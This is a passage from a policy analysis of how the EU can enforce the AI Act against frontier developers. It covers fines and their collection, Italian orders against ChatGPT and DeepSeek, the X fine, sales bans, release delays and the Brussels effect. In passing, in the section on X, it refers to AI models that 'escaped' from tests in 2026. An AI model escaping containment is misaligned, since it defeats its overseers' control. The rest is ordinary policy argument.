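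European subsidiaries make it easier to collect fines from foreign companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries in Ireland. If the fine is addressed to the American parent, the Irish subsidiary's own money isn't automatically available, because the subsidiary is a separate legal person. But the parent's shares in the subsidiary are property in Europe, and so is any money the subsidiary owes the parent.

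Challenging a Commission fine in court also doesn't normally postpone payment. Companies usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so the EU can collect if it wins.

The Commission can't enforce its fines through courts in California, and it couldn't expect more help from a court in Hangzhou. American courts enforce many foreign judgments in private disputes, but since the early nineteenth century they have refused to enforce other countries' penal laws. Most states, including California, have adopted a model statute on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and penalties.

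A developer's exposure to fines and sales bans depends on what it has in Europe or expects to earn there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices, contracts and many paying customers there. Alibaba has a large online shopping business in Europe as well as its AI models. A small lab that only posts model weights online may have nothing that a European court can reach.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

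Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a search engine for faces, which it sells mainly to American police forces. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to nearly €96 million.

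No regulator has reported collecting any of the fines against Clearview. The company said that it had no office or customers in the EU, that the GDPR didn't apply to it, and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. After the first two fines, it still ignored the other regulators and kept Europeans' faces in its database. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, hoping that managers who travel to Europe would be easier to reach than a company that doesn't sell there.

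This is the best case for premise 4. It shows that a large fine can have no effect if the company has no assets in Europe and doesn't want customers there. The leading American AI labs are not in that position, but a lab that had already left the European market would be closer to it, so this premise depends heavily on the one about withdrawal.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The Garante had found no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data for training, and no check on users' ages.

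The Garante then listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned on 28 April. OpenAI had published clearer information about its use of personal data, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It hadn't retrained the model or deleted the data it had collected. Still, one country's regulator got OpenAI to change its product in four weeks, although the company had no office in the EU at the time.

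The fine was much less effective than the suspension order, which worked within a month. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, some twenty months after the suspension. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate at nearly twenty times what it had earned in Italy during the period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so it had produced nothing three years after the suspension.

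The Garante tried the same approach on DeepSeek in January 2025, when the Chinese company's chatbot suddenly became popular. It asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, which made it much harder for new users to find. But many Italians could still reach the website, people who had installed the app could keep using it, and anyone could still download DeepSeek's open weights. The order reduced DeepSeek's distribution in Italy but did not get the company to cooperate.

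DeepSeek's attitude later softened, at least towards another authority. Italy's competition regulator opened a case in June 2025 over the lack of clear warnings that the chatbot can make things up, and closed it in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. Adding warnings takes little effort, so the promise is only weak evidence of a change in attitude. Still, a company that had said European law didn't apply to it made legally binding commitments to an Italian regulator, presumably because it wanted Italian users.

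Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek had an office in Italy, but OpenAI obeyed at once and DeepSeek at first did not. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had more to gain from obeying. It was about to build a large business selling to European companies, which don't like to buy from suppliers that defy their regulators. DeepSeek earned little from its users and gave its best models away.

### Two years to fine X

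The case against X, Elon Musk's social network, is a better guide to how the AI Act might work, because the Commission ran it under a similar procedure. X came under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) in April 2023, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026).

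The Commission took almost two years to establish fairly simple facts about X. These included a paid blue checkmark that misled users about who was behind an account, and an advertising archive that researchers couldn't use properly (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Anyone with an X account could see the checkmark. It would be much harder to prove that an AI developer should have foreseen its model escaping from a test.

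X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press). The fine still wasn't final almost three years after the Commission opened proceedings. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would impose a fine around the end of 2028, when the models that escaped in 2026 would be long out of date.

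The €120 million fine was modest for a company whose owner is the richest person in the world, but the Commission has since imposed larger ones. On 20 July 2026 it fined AliExpress, Alibaba's shopping site, €550 million under the DSA. Three days later it announced fines of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act. Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova (2026), writing for the law firm Sorainen, report that Google had already begun testing changes to its search engine and app store, and had 60 days to comply fully before daily penalties could begin.

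The AliExpress decision is the closest precedent for Article 55. The Commission found that the company had assessed its risks badly, underestimating the staff it needed to check content and measuring its success with inadequate statistics. AliExpress had to submit a plan for improvement by 20 October. The decision shows that the Commission is willing to punish a foreign company for a poor risk assessment, not just a missing one. It came 28 months after proceedings opened.

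### What a developer can expect to lose

A company that is thinking only about money would compare what it gains by breaking a rule with the penalty it can expect. In its simplest form,

expected sanction = *p* × *F* × *c*

where *p* is the probability of a fine, *F* is its size and *c* is the share that the EU can collect. The table applies this to a lab with a turnover of $50 billion, roughly Anthropic's position for 2026. The probabilities and collection rates are illustrative, since nobody has enough cases to estimate them.

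| Situation | *p* | *F* | *c* | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fine, business in Europe | 20% | $500 million | 95% | $95 million |
| Fine at the ceiling | 20% | $1.5 billion | 95% | $285 million |
| Moderate fine, stricter enforcement | 60% | $500 million | 95% | $285 million |
| Fine the size of X's | 20% | $137 million | 95% | $26 million |
| Moderate fine, no business in Europe | 20% | $500 million | 5% | $5 million |

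Tripling the probability of a fine raises the expected sanction as much as tripling the fine. The EU can raise the probability by hiring more investigators, but raising the maximum fine would require a new law. Losing access to the company's assets reduces the expected sanction the most, by 95% in this example.

An expected fine of $95 million should deter a lab only if breaking the rule would earn less than that. Suppose Europe brings in a fifth of the lab's revenue, or about $830 million a month, and releasing a new model a month early would raise that month's European sales by a tenth. Skipping a safety assessment to release early would then earn $83 million before costs, slightly less than the expected fine. If the fine were set at X's level, breaking the rule would be profitable.

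The formula leaves out several things. A fine two years away worries managers less than one next month, especially if they expect the company to be several times larger by then. But an investigation takes up senior staff's time and alarms business customers, even if it ends without a fine. Sceptics also tend to overlook that companies obey some laws simply because they are laws.

A sales ban would affect a company's decision to comply more than any of these. If Europe brings in a fifth of its revenue, the maximum fine equals about eight weeks of European sales. A ban on all of its models that lasted longer than that would cost it more than the fine, and regulators would not have to collect any money. A ban on one model would cost less, since customers could move to the company's older ones, but it would still hurt a lab that had just spent billions of dollars training its best model.

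Premise 4 is therefore mostly wrong about the American labs that dominate the frontier, because the EU can collect fines from them and take away sales they want. For these labs, the uncertain term is *p*, which depends on whether the Commission has the staff and the will to finish a case. The threat of American retaliation, which a later section covers, affects that will. The premise is mostly right about a developer with no European business. Chinese labs fall between these two cases, with Alibaba much more exposed than DeepSeek.

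### Recalling open weights

A recall works quite well on a model that runs on its developer's servers. Once the developer stops accepting requests from European accounts, every European product that depends on the model loses access to it. Some people will bypass the block, but most businesses won't.

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot obey an order to recall them, even if it wants to. Open weights are a file, and thousands of people may have copies on their own computers that the developer cannot delete or disable. Others will have uploaded the file to different websites or made modified versions under new names.

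The Commission could still reduce ordinary commercial use of the model. The developer could take down its official download page and stop offering updates, large hosting platforms might remove their copies, and European companies would hesitate to build products on a model that the Commission had declared dangerous. But this would do little to stop a criminal who already has the file and wants to use it for cyberattacks.

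For open models, the penalties have to work before release. The threat of a fine can work if the developer has something to lose in Europe. An interim order could also work, but only if the AI Office saw the danger in time, and the Code of Practice lets a developer deliver its model report just before it publishes the weights. The developers that publish the most capable open weights are mostly Chinese and haven't signed the Code. A waiting period between the report and the release, perhaps only for open models above a certain level of capability, would be an effective remedy, but the Act doesn't contain one.

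### The cost to Europeans

A sales ban also harms the people it is meant to protect. European companies have built the leading American models into their customer service, software and research. If one of these models were banned, the companies using it would have to switch to another and retest their products, and some would find that the replacement worked less well.

Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT provides a little evidence. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban. It then recovered, partly because people evaded the ban; the use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose significantly.

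That was in 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and few companies depended on it. A ban today would disrupt automated systems that run all day, and employees couldn't restore their access by using a VPN. The damage would also depend on how many developers the Commission banned at once. If it banned one model and left three comparable ones on the market, most customers could switch within weeks. If it banned all the leading American models, customers would have to choose between weaker European models and Chinese ones that raise security concerns.

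Developers know this, and may doubt that the Commission would ever impose a broad ban. A narrower restriction is a more believable threat. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model as well as withdraw it, so it could seek to reserve a model's hacking abilities for vetted security companies, or to stop new European customers from signing up until the developer fixes a problem. With a pause on sign-ups, existing customers could keep using the model while the developer lost new sales to its competitors.

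## Whether developers would rather withhold models from Europe

Developers, like the Commission, can take a model off the European market, and nothing in the AI Act makes them sell to Europeans. Premise 5, that developers can withhold their models from Europe, is therefore literally true. But it helps the sceptic only if developers would rather withhold their models than follow the rules, or if EU officials believe they would.

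"Withholding" covers several decisions, some of which cost a company far more than others. The most drastic is to leave, closing European accounts and turning European customers away. A delay is much milder. OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to Americans in December 2024 and to people in the EU at the end of February 2025. A company can also keep one product out of a market it otherwise serves. Google shut Google News in Spain in 2014 over a law that would have made it pay publishers, and reopened it in 2022 after Spain changed the law. Or the company can offer Europeans a reduced version. When Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, it could chat but couldn't generate images.

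People making political arguments often lump these together. A January 2025 commentary in Fortune listed Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features as products that European law had delayed. All have since launched in the EU, at least in part.

### What Europe is worth to a developer

Anthropic has disclosed more about its sales than most labs, because it had to before its stock-market listing. According to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. The EU's share must be smaller, because that third also includes Britain, Japan, India and every other foreign market. A tenth is a reasonable guess for the EU. A fifth is probably too high, because it would be three-fifths of Anthropic's foreign sales.

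When Anthropic announced new offices in Paris and Munich, The Decoder reported that the company's sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had risen more than ninefold in a year, faster than anywhere else. Anthropic also said that the number of customers there on course to spend over $100,000 a year had grown more than tenfold. Both figures include Britain and the Gulf states, and both started from a low base. The company has since opened an office in Milan, its sixth in Europe, and Engineers Ireland reported that it would create 200 jobs in Ireland, which would be unusual for a company planning to leave.

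User numbers are a poor guide to revenue. Anthropic reported in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, far more than the foreign share of its sales. OpenAI, which has to publish European user numbers under the Digital Services Act, counted about 120 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU in the six months to September 2025. ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users worldwide. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that roughly a seventh of ChatGPT's users were in the EU. Most of them paid nothing and used computing power that OpenAI had to pay for, so it could lose many European users without losing much money.

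Business customers are different, partly because many of them operate on several continents. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra's investor research page *Anthropic*. A firm like that would have trouble building its work around a model that its Frankfurt office couldn't use, so Anthropic could lose some American sales as well if it left Europe.

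### When staying pays

A company that cares only about money stays in Europe as long as

*s* × *R* × *m* > *C* + *S*

where *R* is its worldwide revenue, *s* is the EU's share of that revenue, and *m* is the fraction of European revenue left after paying the costs that leaving would save. *C* is the yearly cost of compliance and *S* is the expected sanction.

**Revenue.** On the figures in its stock-market filing, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

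**Margin.** The relevant margin is what Anthropic keeps from its European revenue after the costs of serving European customers. The company had an overall operating loss in the third quarter, but that includes the costs of training models and paying researchers, which it would have even without European customers. Sacra puts third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. Not all of that went on serving customers, but even if it had, 42% of revenue would have been left. Allowing for European staff and the cut that cloud companies take for reselling Claude, 30% is a cautious assumption.

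The best-known estimates of compliance costs concern a different part of the Act. A 2021 study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality-management system for high-risk AI at €193,000 to €330,000. A frontier developer's duties will cost far more. We assume a cost of $100 million a year, which would pay for 200 specialists at $400,000 each and $20 million of computing for tests. This is probably too high, since Anthropic would do much of the testing anyway.

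**Sanction.** The moderate fine in the earlier example gives an expected sanction of $95 million.

The table shows the result for different assumed EU shares.

| EU share of revenue | Yearly profit from the EU | Compliance plus expected sanction | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3 billion | $195 million | $2.8 billion |
| 10% | $1.5 billion | $195 million | $1.3 billion |
| 5% | $750 million | $195 million | $555 million |
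| 1.3% | $195 million | $195 million | None |

On these assumptions, leaving would make sense only if the EU's share fell to about 1.3%. The calculation also overstates the cost of staying, because it includes both compliance costs and fines, and a company that complied properly would expect smaller fines.

The sceptic's best reply is that compliance may slow a developer down everywhere. Much of the work the Act requires comes before release, and a lab that finishes its European risk assessment late may hold the model back worldwide. If a new model raises sales by a tenth and the Act delays each release by a month, Anthropic would lose about $125 million in profit per release. With four releases a year, that adds $500 million to the cost of staying in the EU. Leaving would then be the better choice if the EU's share were 4%, but not if it were 10%. Anthropic could also avoid most of the loss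 by releasing the model elsewhere first.

A shortage of chips also makes Europe worth less than the table suggests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter loss came after it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. A company in that position could leave Europe and use the freed capacity to serve other customers. But a shortage is a reason to turn away the least profitable customers, who aren't necessarily the European ones.

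On the other hand, the table counts only one year's profit, and a developer that leaves Europe also gives up profit in later years, which could be larger as spending grows. Sacra reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so losing a German manufacturer to OpenAI in 2026 could cost Anthropic much more by 2028.

All this makes a full departure by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google very unlikely. A departure is easier to imagine for a Chinese lab that publishes its weights and sells little in Europe. If such a lab earned $15 million a year there and compliance cost $20 million, it would be better off leaving than complying. If it had nothing in Europe for a court to seize, it would earn more by keeping its European users and ignoring the Act.

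Delay is much cheaper, even for a lab with a large European business. If a lab has $5 billion in yearly European sales, a 71-day delay to a model that would have raised those sales by a tenth costs it about $97 million in revenue, or $29 million in profit. A company might well accept that loss to give its lawyers more time. This suggests that developers would stay in Europe but sometimes release products there late, which is roughly what they have done.

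### How often developers have held models back

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each one reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the United States and, if not, gives the most likely reason based on public sources.

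| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days | None |

The last row covers the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. Europeans had to wait for such a model only once, when Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late. European developers could still use it through the API from the first day.

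GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release and attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product. GovAI seems to have counted the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 67. If so, a model affected in both places counts twice, and the 56 cases attributed to regulation may involve fewer than 56 models.

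The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its application to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. Britain kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU but had fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

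GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model releases. The duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the AI Office couldn't yet punish anyone for breaking them. Still, delays became less common over time, and the researchers found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that came late to the EU or the UK. If the duties alone had been enough to deter developers, some sign should have appeared by then.

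The study's count of 56 could be too high, because companies rarely publish their reasons for a delay, and when they do, they have an interest in blaming regulation rather than an unfinished product. The count also gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model, and it omits any model that a company held back everywhere because of European rules. The study doesn't cover xAI or any Chinese developer.

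Press coverage went further than the findings. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) wrote that GovAI's study showed EU rules "stalling AI adoption", but the study counted model releases, not how many people or companies used the models. Figueiredo (2026) stays closer to the evidence in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* and reports the researchers' warning that enforcing the AI Act could create new barriers.

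That warning concerns the months since August 2026, which the data doesn't cover. Repeating the count would test it well, because data protection law affects releases in both the EU and Britain, but only the EU has the AI Act. If the gap between 11% and 7% widens after August 2026, mainly for models above the 10^25 threshold, the Act is a likely cause. If delays rise equally in both places, it probably isn't. A few months of releases won't settle the matter, and the Commission's first order to a developer will be a better test than the August 2026 start date.

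### Meta's image models

Meta has the highest rate of delay in GovAI's data. The best-known case is its decision to withhold its multimodal Llama models from European developers.

In spring 2024 Meta told European users that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts and photos, and privacy campaigners complained to regulators in several countries. In June the Irish data protection authority, which supervises Meta for the EU, asked it to wait, and Meta paused the plan. A month later the company told the news site Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal model in the EU, saying the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. It still planned to release the model in Britain.

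The first models affected were two in Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, that could interpret images. Their licence excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. The smaller text-only models in the same release had no such exclusion. With Llama 4, in April 2025, the exclusion covered the whole family because every model in it could handle images.

Meta's dispute was about data protection, not the AI Act, and it never came close to leaving the EU. Meta earns more than a fifth of its revenue in Europe, nearly all from advertising, whereas it gave the Llama models away. It withheld free models from Europe but kept its profitable advertising business there, as the calculation above would predict.

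The decision may have hurt Meta a little too. Mistral and Alibaba both released open models that could read images at around the same time as Llama 3.2, so European developers had alternatives. The licence restricted European developers but not the users of finished products. A French start-up therefore couldn't build on Llama 4, though its employees could use an American competitor's product built on it.

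### Is a missing model a failure of the law?

A model's absence from Europe sometimes means that the law is working. Article 55 is supposed to keep a model from Europeans until its developer can show that it has adequate safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon. Similarly, a medicines regulator hasn't failed just because a drug company delays a launch to finish a safety trial.

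The delays in GovAI's data mostly don't look like that. If slow guidance was an important cause, some companies were holding back models they could have released lawfully, and Europeans waited without becoming any safer. The difference between the EU and Britain supports this but doesn't prove it. Stricter enforcement may have given people in the EU better privacy in return for the wait, but GovAI didn't measure privacy. In Meta's case it's hard to see what anyone gained, because the licence kept European companies from using the image models without removing anyone's photos from the training data.

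Withholding a model also does little about dangers that cross borders. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that overly strict rules could deny people in the UK the technology's benefits without significantly reducing global risks. The EU has the same problem, but it should be smaller there, because developers have more to lose and so more reason to make a model safer instead of withholding it. If they withhold it, the AI Office generally loses its powers over the model, but a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital.

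### Threats that nobody carries out

In May 2023, while the European Parliament was working on its version of the Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company opened an office in Dublin that year.

A threat to withhold a model from Europe can influence a regulator even if the regulator thinks it's probably a bluff. Suppose the AI Office wants to order a lab to add a safeguard, and believes there is a 10% chance that the lab will pull its best model from Europe in response. If losing the model would cost European businesses €5 billion, the expected cost of the order is €500 million. The Office might then ask for a weaker safeguard, even though the lab would have stayed.

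The lab knows how much it earns in Europe and how much the safeguard would cost, while the AI Office has to guess. Officials also have personal reasons to be cautious about issuing orders, since they would probably be blamed if a popular model disappeared a week later, but few people would notice if they accepted a mediocre safety plan.

Competition weakens the threat. If Anthropic left alone, its European customers would move to OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic would find it hard to win them back. A threat is more believable when a rule is so costly that every developer might respond in the same way, or when the threat is only to delay a release, which could cost the lab as little as $29 million. The Office should therefore worry more about a developer releasing its next model in Europe two months late than about the developer leaving.

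John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays when they design and apply AI rules. That is sensible, because delays have real drawbacks. But if policymakers do this, a developer can gain influence over the rules by delaying a product, or by letting officials think it might. Markeviciute cites a proposal to make the EU's data rules more workable for AI as a sign that Brussels has recognised the problem. Withheld products may have contributed to that proposal, although European companies had also been asking for looser data rules.

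A count of delayed releases can't measure this kind of influence. If the AI Office dropped every demand a developer might object to, models would arrive in Europe on time and GovAI's figure for the EU would fall.

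## How EU rules could spread beyond Europe: the Brussels effect

A developer that keeps selling in Europe could use the same safeguards for all its customers, or give those outside Europe weaker ones than the AI Act requires. Premise 6 of the sceptical argument is that the changes developers make for Europe stay in Europe. Weaker safeguards elsewhere could also harm Europeans, because someone in Ohio could use a less protected version of a model to attack a hospital in Munich.

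The opposing theory is the *Brussels effect*, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through markets or imitation, without any international agreement. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU had been reshaping global commerce in this way while most observers underestimated its power. The effect is *de facto* when companies follow EU rules in other markets because one standard is cheaper or easier than several. It is *de jure* when other governments adopt laws modelled on EU rules. Premise 6 concerns what developers do, so it conflicts mainly with the de facto effect.

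### Bradford's five conditions

A jurisdiction can regulate the world alone only if it meets five conditions at once, according to Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*:

1. a large and fairly uniform consumer market;
2. regulators with the expertise and powers to make use of that market;
3. the political will to write strict rules;
4. targets that can't easily move away from the rules;
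5. *non-divisibility*, which means that companies can't cheaply follow a rule in one market and ignore it in the others.

If any of these conditions is missing, a company can avoid changing what it does. It can stop selling in a small market or break a weak regulator's rules. A company that follows another country's stricter rule everywhere already complies in Europe. Bradford's example of missing political will is the United States, which has a huge market and capable agencies but has mostly been unwilling to regulate since the early 1990s.

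Whether a rule can be avoided by moving elsewhere depends on whom it targets. An investor can shift money to a country with looser rules, but consumers mostly stay where they live, and a company that wants to sell to them has to follow the local law. The EU has focused on consumer markets and the environment, while American regulators focused on finance, where capital can move abroad.

Bradford thinks non-divisibility is the most important part of the theory, because it explains why some rules spread and others don't. The obstacle to dividing a product can be legal. For example, two companies can't merge everywhere except in Europe, so an EU veto stops the whole merger. It can be technical, when engineers can't separate one market's service from another's, or economic, when separate versions would lose the savings of mass production. Some companies that could divide their products still don't,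 because they want a single global brand or don't want to tell Americans that Europeans get better protection.

Frontier AI meets the first four conditions unevenly. The European market is big enough to keep the leading American labs there. Because the Act applies to sales, a lab can't avoid it by moving its engineers out of Europe. The rules are strict as written, but the Code of Practice seems to build partly on existing practice, as Stelling and colleagues suggest. A rule can't spread a practice that a company had already adopted everywhere. Enforcement is the weakest point because the AI Office has a small staff. If a developer can ignore the Act in Europe, it won't have a compliant version to offer elsewhere.

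### Four kinds of influence

People use "Brussels effect" for almost any influence that EU law has abroad. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four kinds, which a duty to report serious incidents can illustrate:

- **Direct extraterritorial application.** OpenAI must report an incident to the AI Office because it sells a model in Europe.
- **De facto spread.** OpenAI also sends such reports to Japan, although no Japanese law requires it to.
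- **De jure spread.** Japan passes a reporting law modelled on the EU's.
- **Treaties and standards.** The EU and Japan agree on a common reporting rule, which each then puts into its own law.

Only the last three spread a rule beyond the European market. When an American lab signs the Code of Practice or files a report in Brussels, it is dealing with the law of a place where it does business. This is evidence about coverage and compliance, and it doesn't refute premise 6.

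Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that compliance costs and potential fines could deter American investment in AI. If that happened, Americans would bear some of the Act's cost without necessarily getting any of its protection.

EU rules can also spread through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in four African countries, distinguishes direct exposure to the Act from exposure through European customers, who may add audit clauses and supplier duties to their contracts. A software company in Africa might therefore have to produce evidence of its AI governance to keep a client in Germany, even if the Act doesn't apply to the company. A frontier lab has more bargaining power than most suppliers, but its large European customers could ask for similar terms.

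De facto spread can in principle lead to de jure spread, because a company that already follows an EU rule everywhere has a reason to lobby other governments to impose it on its competitors. But Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, whose 2022 study is the most detailed on the subject, found only one EU regulation for which anyone had demonstrated this effect, a voluntary scheme for environmental management. Governments more often copy EU law because it gives them a ready-made text. Bradford points out that EU rules are detailed and available in many languages, which helps countries with fewer experts of their own.

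Treaties are slower because other governments have to agree. Bradford expects the EU to turn to them when the market mechanism fails to reach countries that matter to its exporters. The EU apparently doesn't want to rely on markets alone for AI. It is now seeking an international agreement on AI security, and Uuk writes that it has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

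### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, treat de facto spread as a choice about profit. A company that stays in the EU must pay to develop a compliant product. It then asks whether to sell that product in other countries too, or to keep a separate version for them. If we leave out the cost of complying with other countries' laws, it will use the European version everywhere when

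*D* > *L* + *V*

where *D* is the cost of maintaining two versions, *L* is the revenue it would lose outside Europe because customers there like the compliant version less, and *V* is the extra running cost of complying outside Europe.

The formula leaves out the one-off cost of compliance because the company has to pay it for Europe anyway. An expensive rule can therefore spread easily if most of the expense comes at the start, while a cheap one may stay in Europe if it irritates customers or adds a little to the cost of every sale.

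*D* tends to be high when compliance requires what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", a change near the start of development. If a rule affects the training data, for instance, a company that wants two versions may have to train two models. If it can comply by adding a notice to a website, the fork comes late and costs almost nothing. Adding one more difference is also cheaper for a company that already has a separate European product.

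Europe's share of sales also affects the formula. *L* and *V* grow with sales outside Europe, but *D* mostly doesn't. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. If a lab earns only about a tenth of its revenue there, any loss from applying a European rule worldwide would affect the other nine-tenths of its business.

They thought a de facto effect was likely for some "high-risk" AI products, especially medical devices. Manufacturers usually sell one device worldwide, and a second version might need its own expensive safety studies. They also thought an effect was plausible for software that manages workers. They expected little effect on credit scoring and government uses, where suppliers already adapt to each country. They also expected little effect from outright bans, since a company can stop selling a banned product in Europe and keep selling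 it elsewhere. AI World reports that Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, also expected the bans' effects to stay largely within Europe and thought transparency duties would change behaviour only slightly.

These predictions concerned the Commission's draft of April 2021, which had no duties for general-purpose models. The Council, where the member states negotiate, was still debating whether to add some. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for some of these models if the final law covered them and compliance required changes in training. But they were mainly thinking of models that other companies would build into high-risk products, such as a hiring tool based on GPT-3, and didn't analyse today's duties to assess systemic risk or protect a model's weights.

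So the study is not a forecast about Articles 53 and 55, though its method still works for them. Its most confident predictions are also untested, because the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

### Apple's rules for European iPhones

Siegmann and Anderljung also guessed that much of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would have only a weak de facto effect. They reasoned that the conduct the law restricted was profitable and that companies could cheaply behave differently in different places, as Apple soon did.

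To comply with the DMA, Apple (2024) announced new ways to distribute iPhone apps and process payments, support for other companies' browser engines, and more than 600 new APIs that let apps use the phone's functions. Fortune (2024) reported that Apple would release the changes in a software update for the 27 EU countries. According to Apple's *Update on apps distributed in the European Union* (2024), the changes "do not apply to apps distributed anywhere else in the world".

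This was a lot of engineering for one region, and Apple could have offered the result to everyone at little extra cost. But it would then have lost some control over its app store outside Europe, and the fees that come with that control, so *L* in the formula was large. Apple gave a different reason, saying that opening the phone would expose users to more privacy and security threats. Both reasons favoured keeping the changes in Europe, and both may have influenced the decision.

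The iPhone's charging port went the other way. EU law required new phones to use the USB-C port by the end of 2024, and Apple switched the iPhone to it worldwide in 2023. A different port for Europe would have meant separate parts and separate stocks of phones, while a phone's software can simply check which country its owner is in. (Apple had already moved its laptops and most iPads to USB-C, so the law may only have brought the change forward.)

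European rules for frontier models might not stay in Europe as Apple's did, even though the models are also software. A frontier model resembles the port in one respect, since a single expensive training run produces the model that customers everywhere use. Its developer may also lose less by complying. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) argues that AI companies can't create enough trust in their products by themselves, so regulation can help them sell. If American banks prefer a model that meets European safety rules, *L* is negative and the developer gains by applying those rules outside Europe too.

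Competition could reverse the Brussels effect. When a few large companies dominate a market, they can all adopt a rule without losing customers to each other, as Google and Facebook did when they applied an EU code on hate speech worldwide. Crum doubts that AI will stay as concentrated as the rest of the internet economy. A lab that makes its model more cautious everywhere may lose customers in Brazil to a Chinese competitor that hasn't signed the Code.

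### Which duties can stay in Europe?

*Divisibility* is how cheaply a company can follow a rule in one market while ignoring it in others. It varies a lot among the Act's requirements for AI companies.

| What the developer does | Can it do this for Europe alone? | Main cost of keeping it in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses training data | Only with a separate model | Another training run |
| Secures model weights | Only with a separate model | Another model to train and maintain |
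| Evaluates risks | Not the findings, but it can limit many safeguards to Europe | Separate settings, and legal risk elsewhere |
| Publishes documents | Hardly | Blocking foreign readers, who can easily get copies |
| Reports incidents | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Labels AI content | Yes | Checking where the user is |
| Changes product features | Usually | A second version of the software |

**Training data.** If European publishers opt out of AI training and a lab wants to respect this only in Europe, it would need to train one model without their work and another with it. Most labs would rather train one model, because a second training run is expensive. A run of 10^25 operations takes roughly 7 million hours on a single H100 chip, at the speed assumed earlier. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the extra run would cost about $14 million, or about $700 million for a model trained with fifty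 times as much computation.

Developers could still train one model on everything, including the publishers' work, and argue that EU copyright law doesn't govern copying in the United States, which is a fairly good argument. The duty that is most expensive to confine to Europe is therefore also one of the hardest to enforce abroad.

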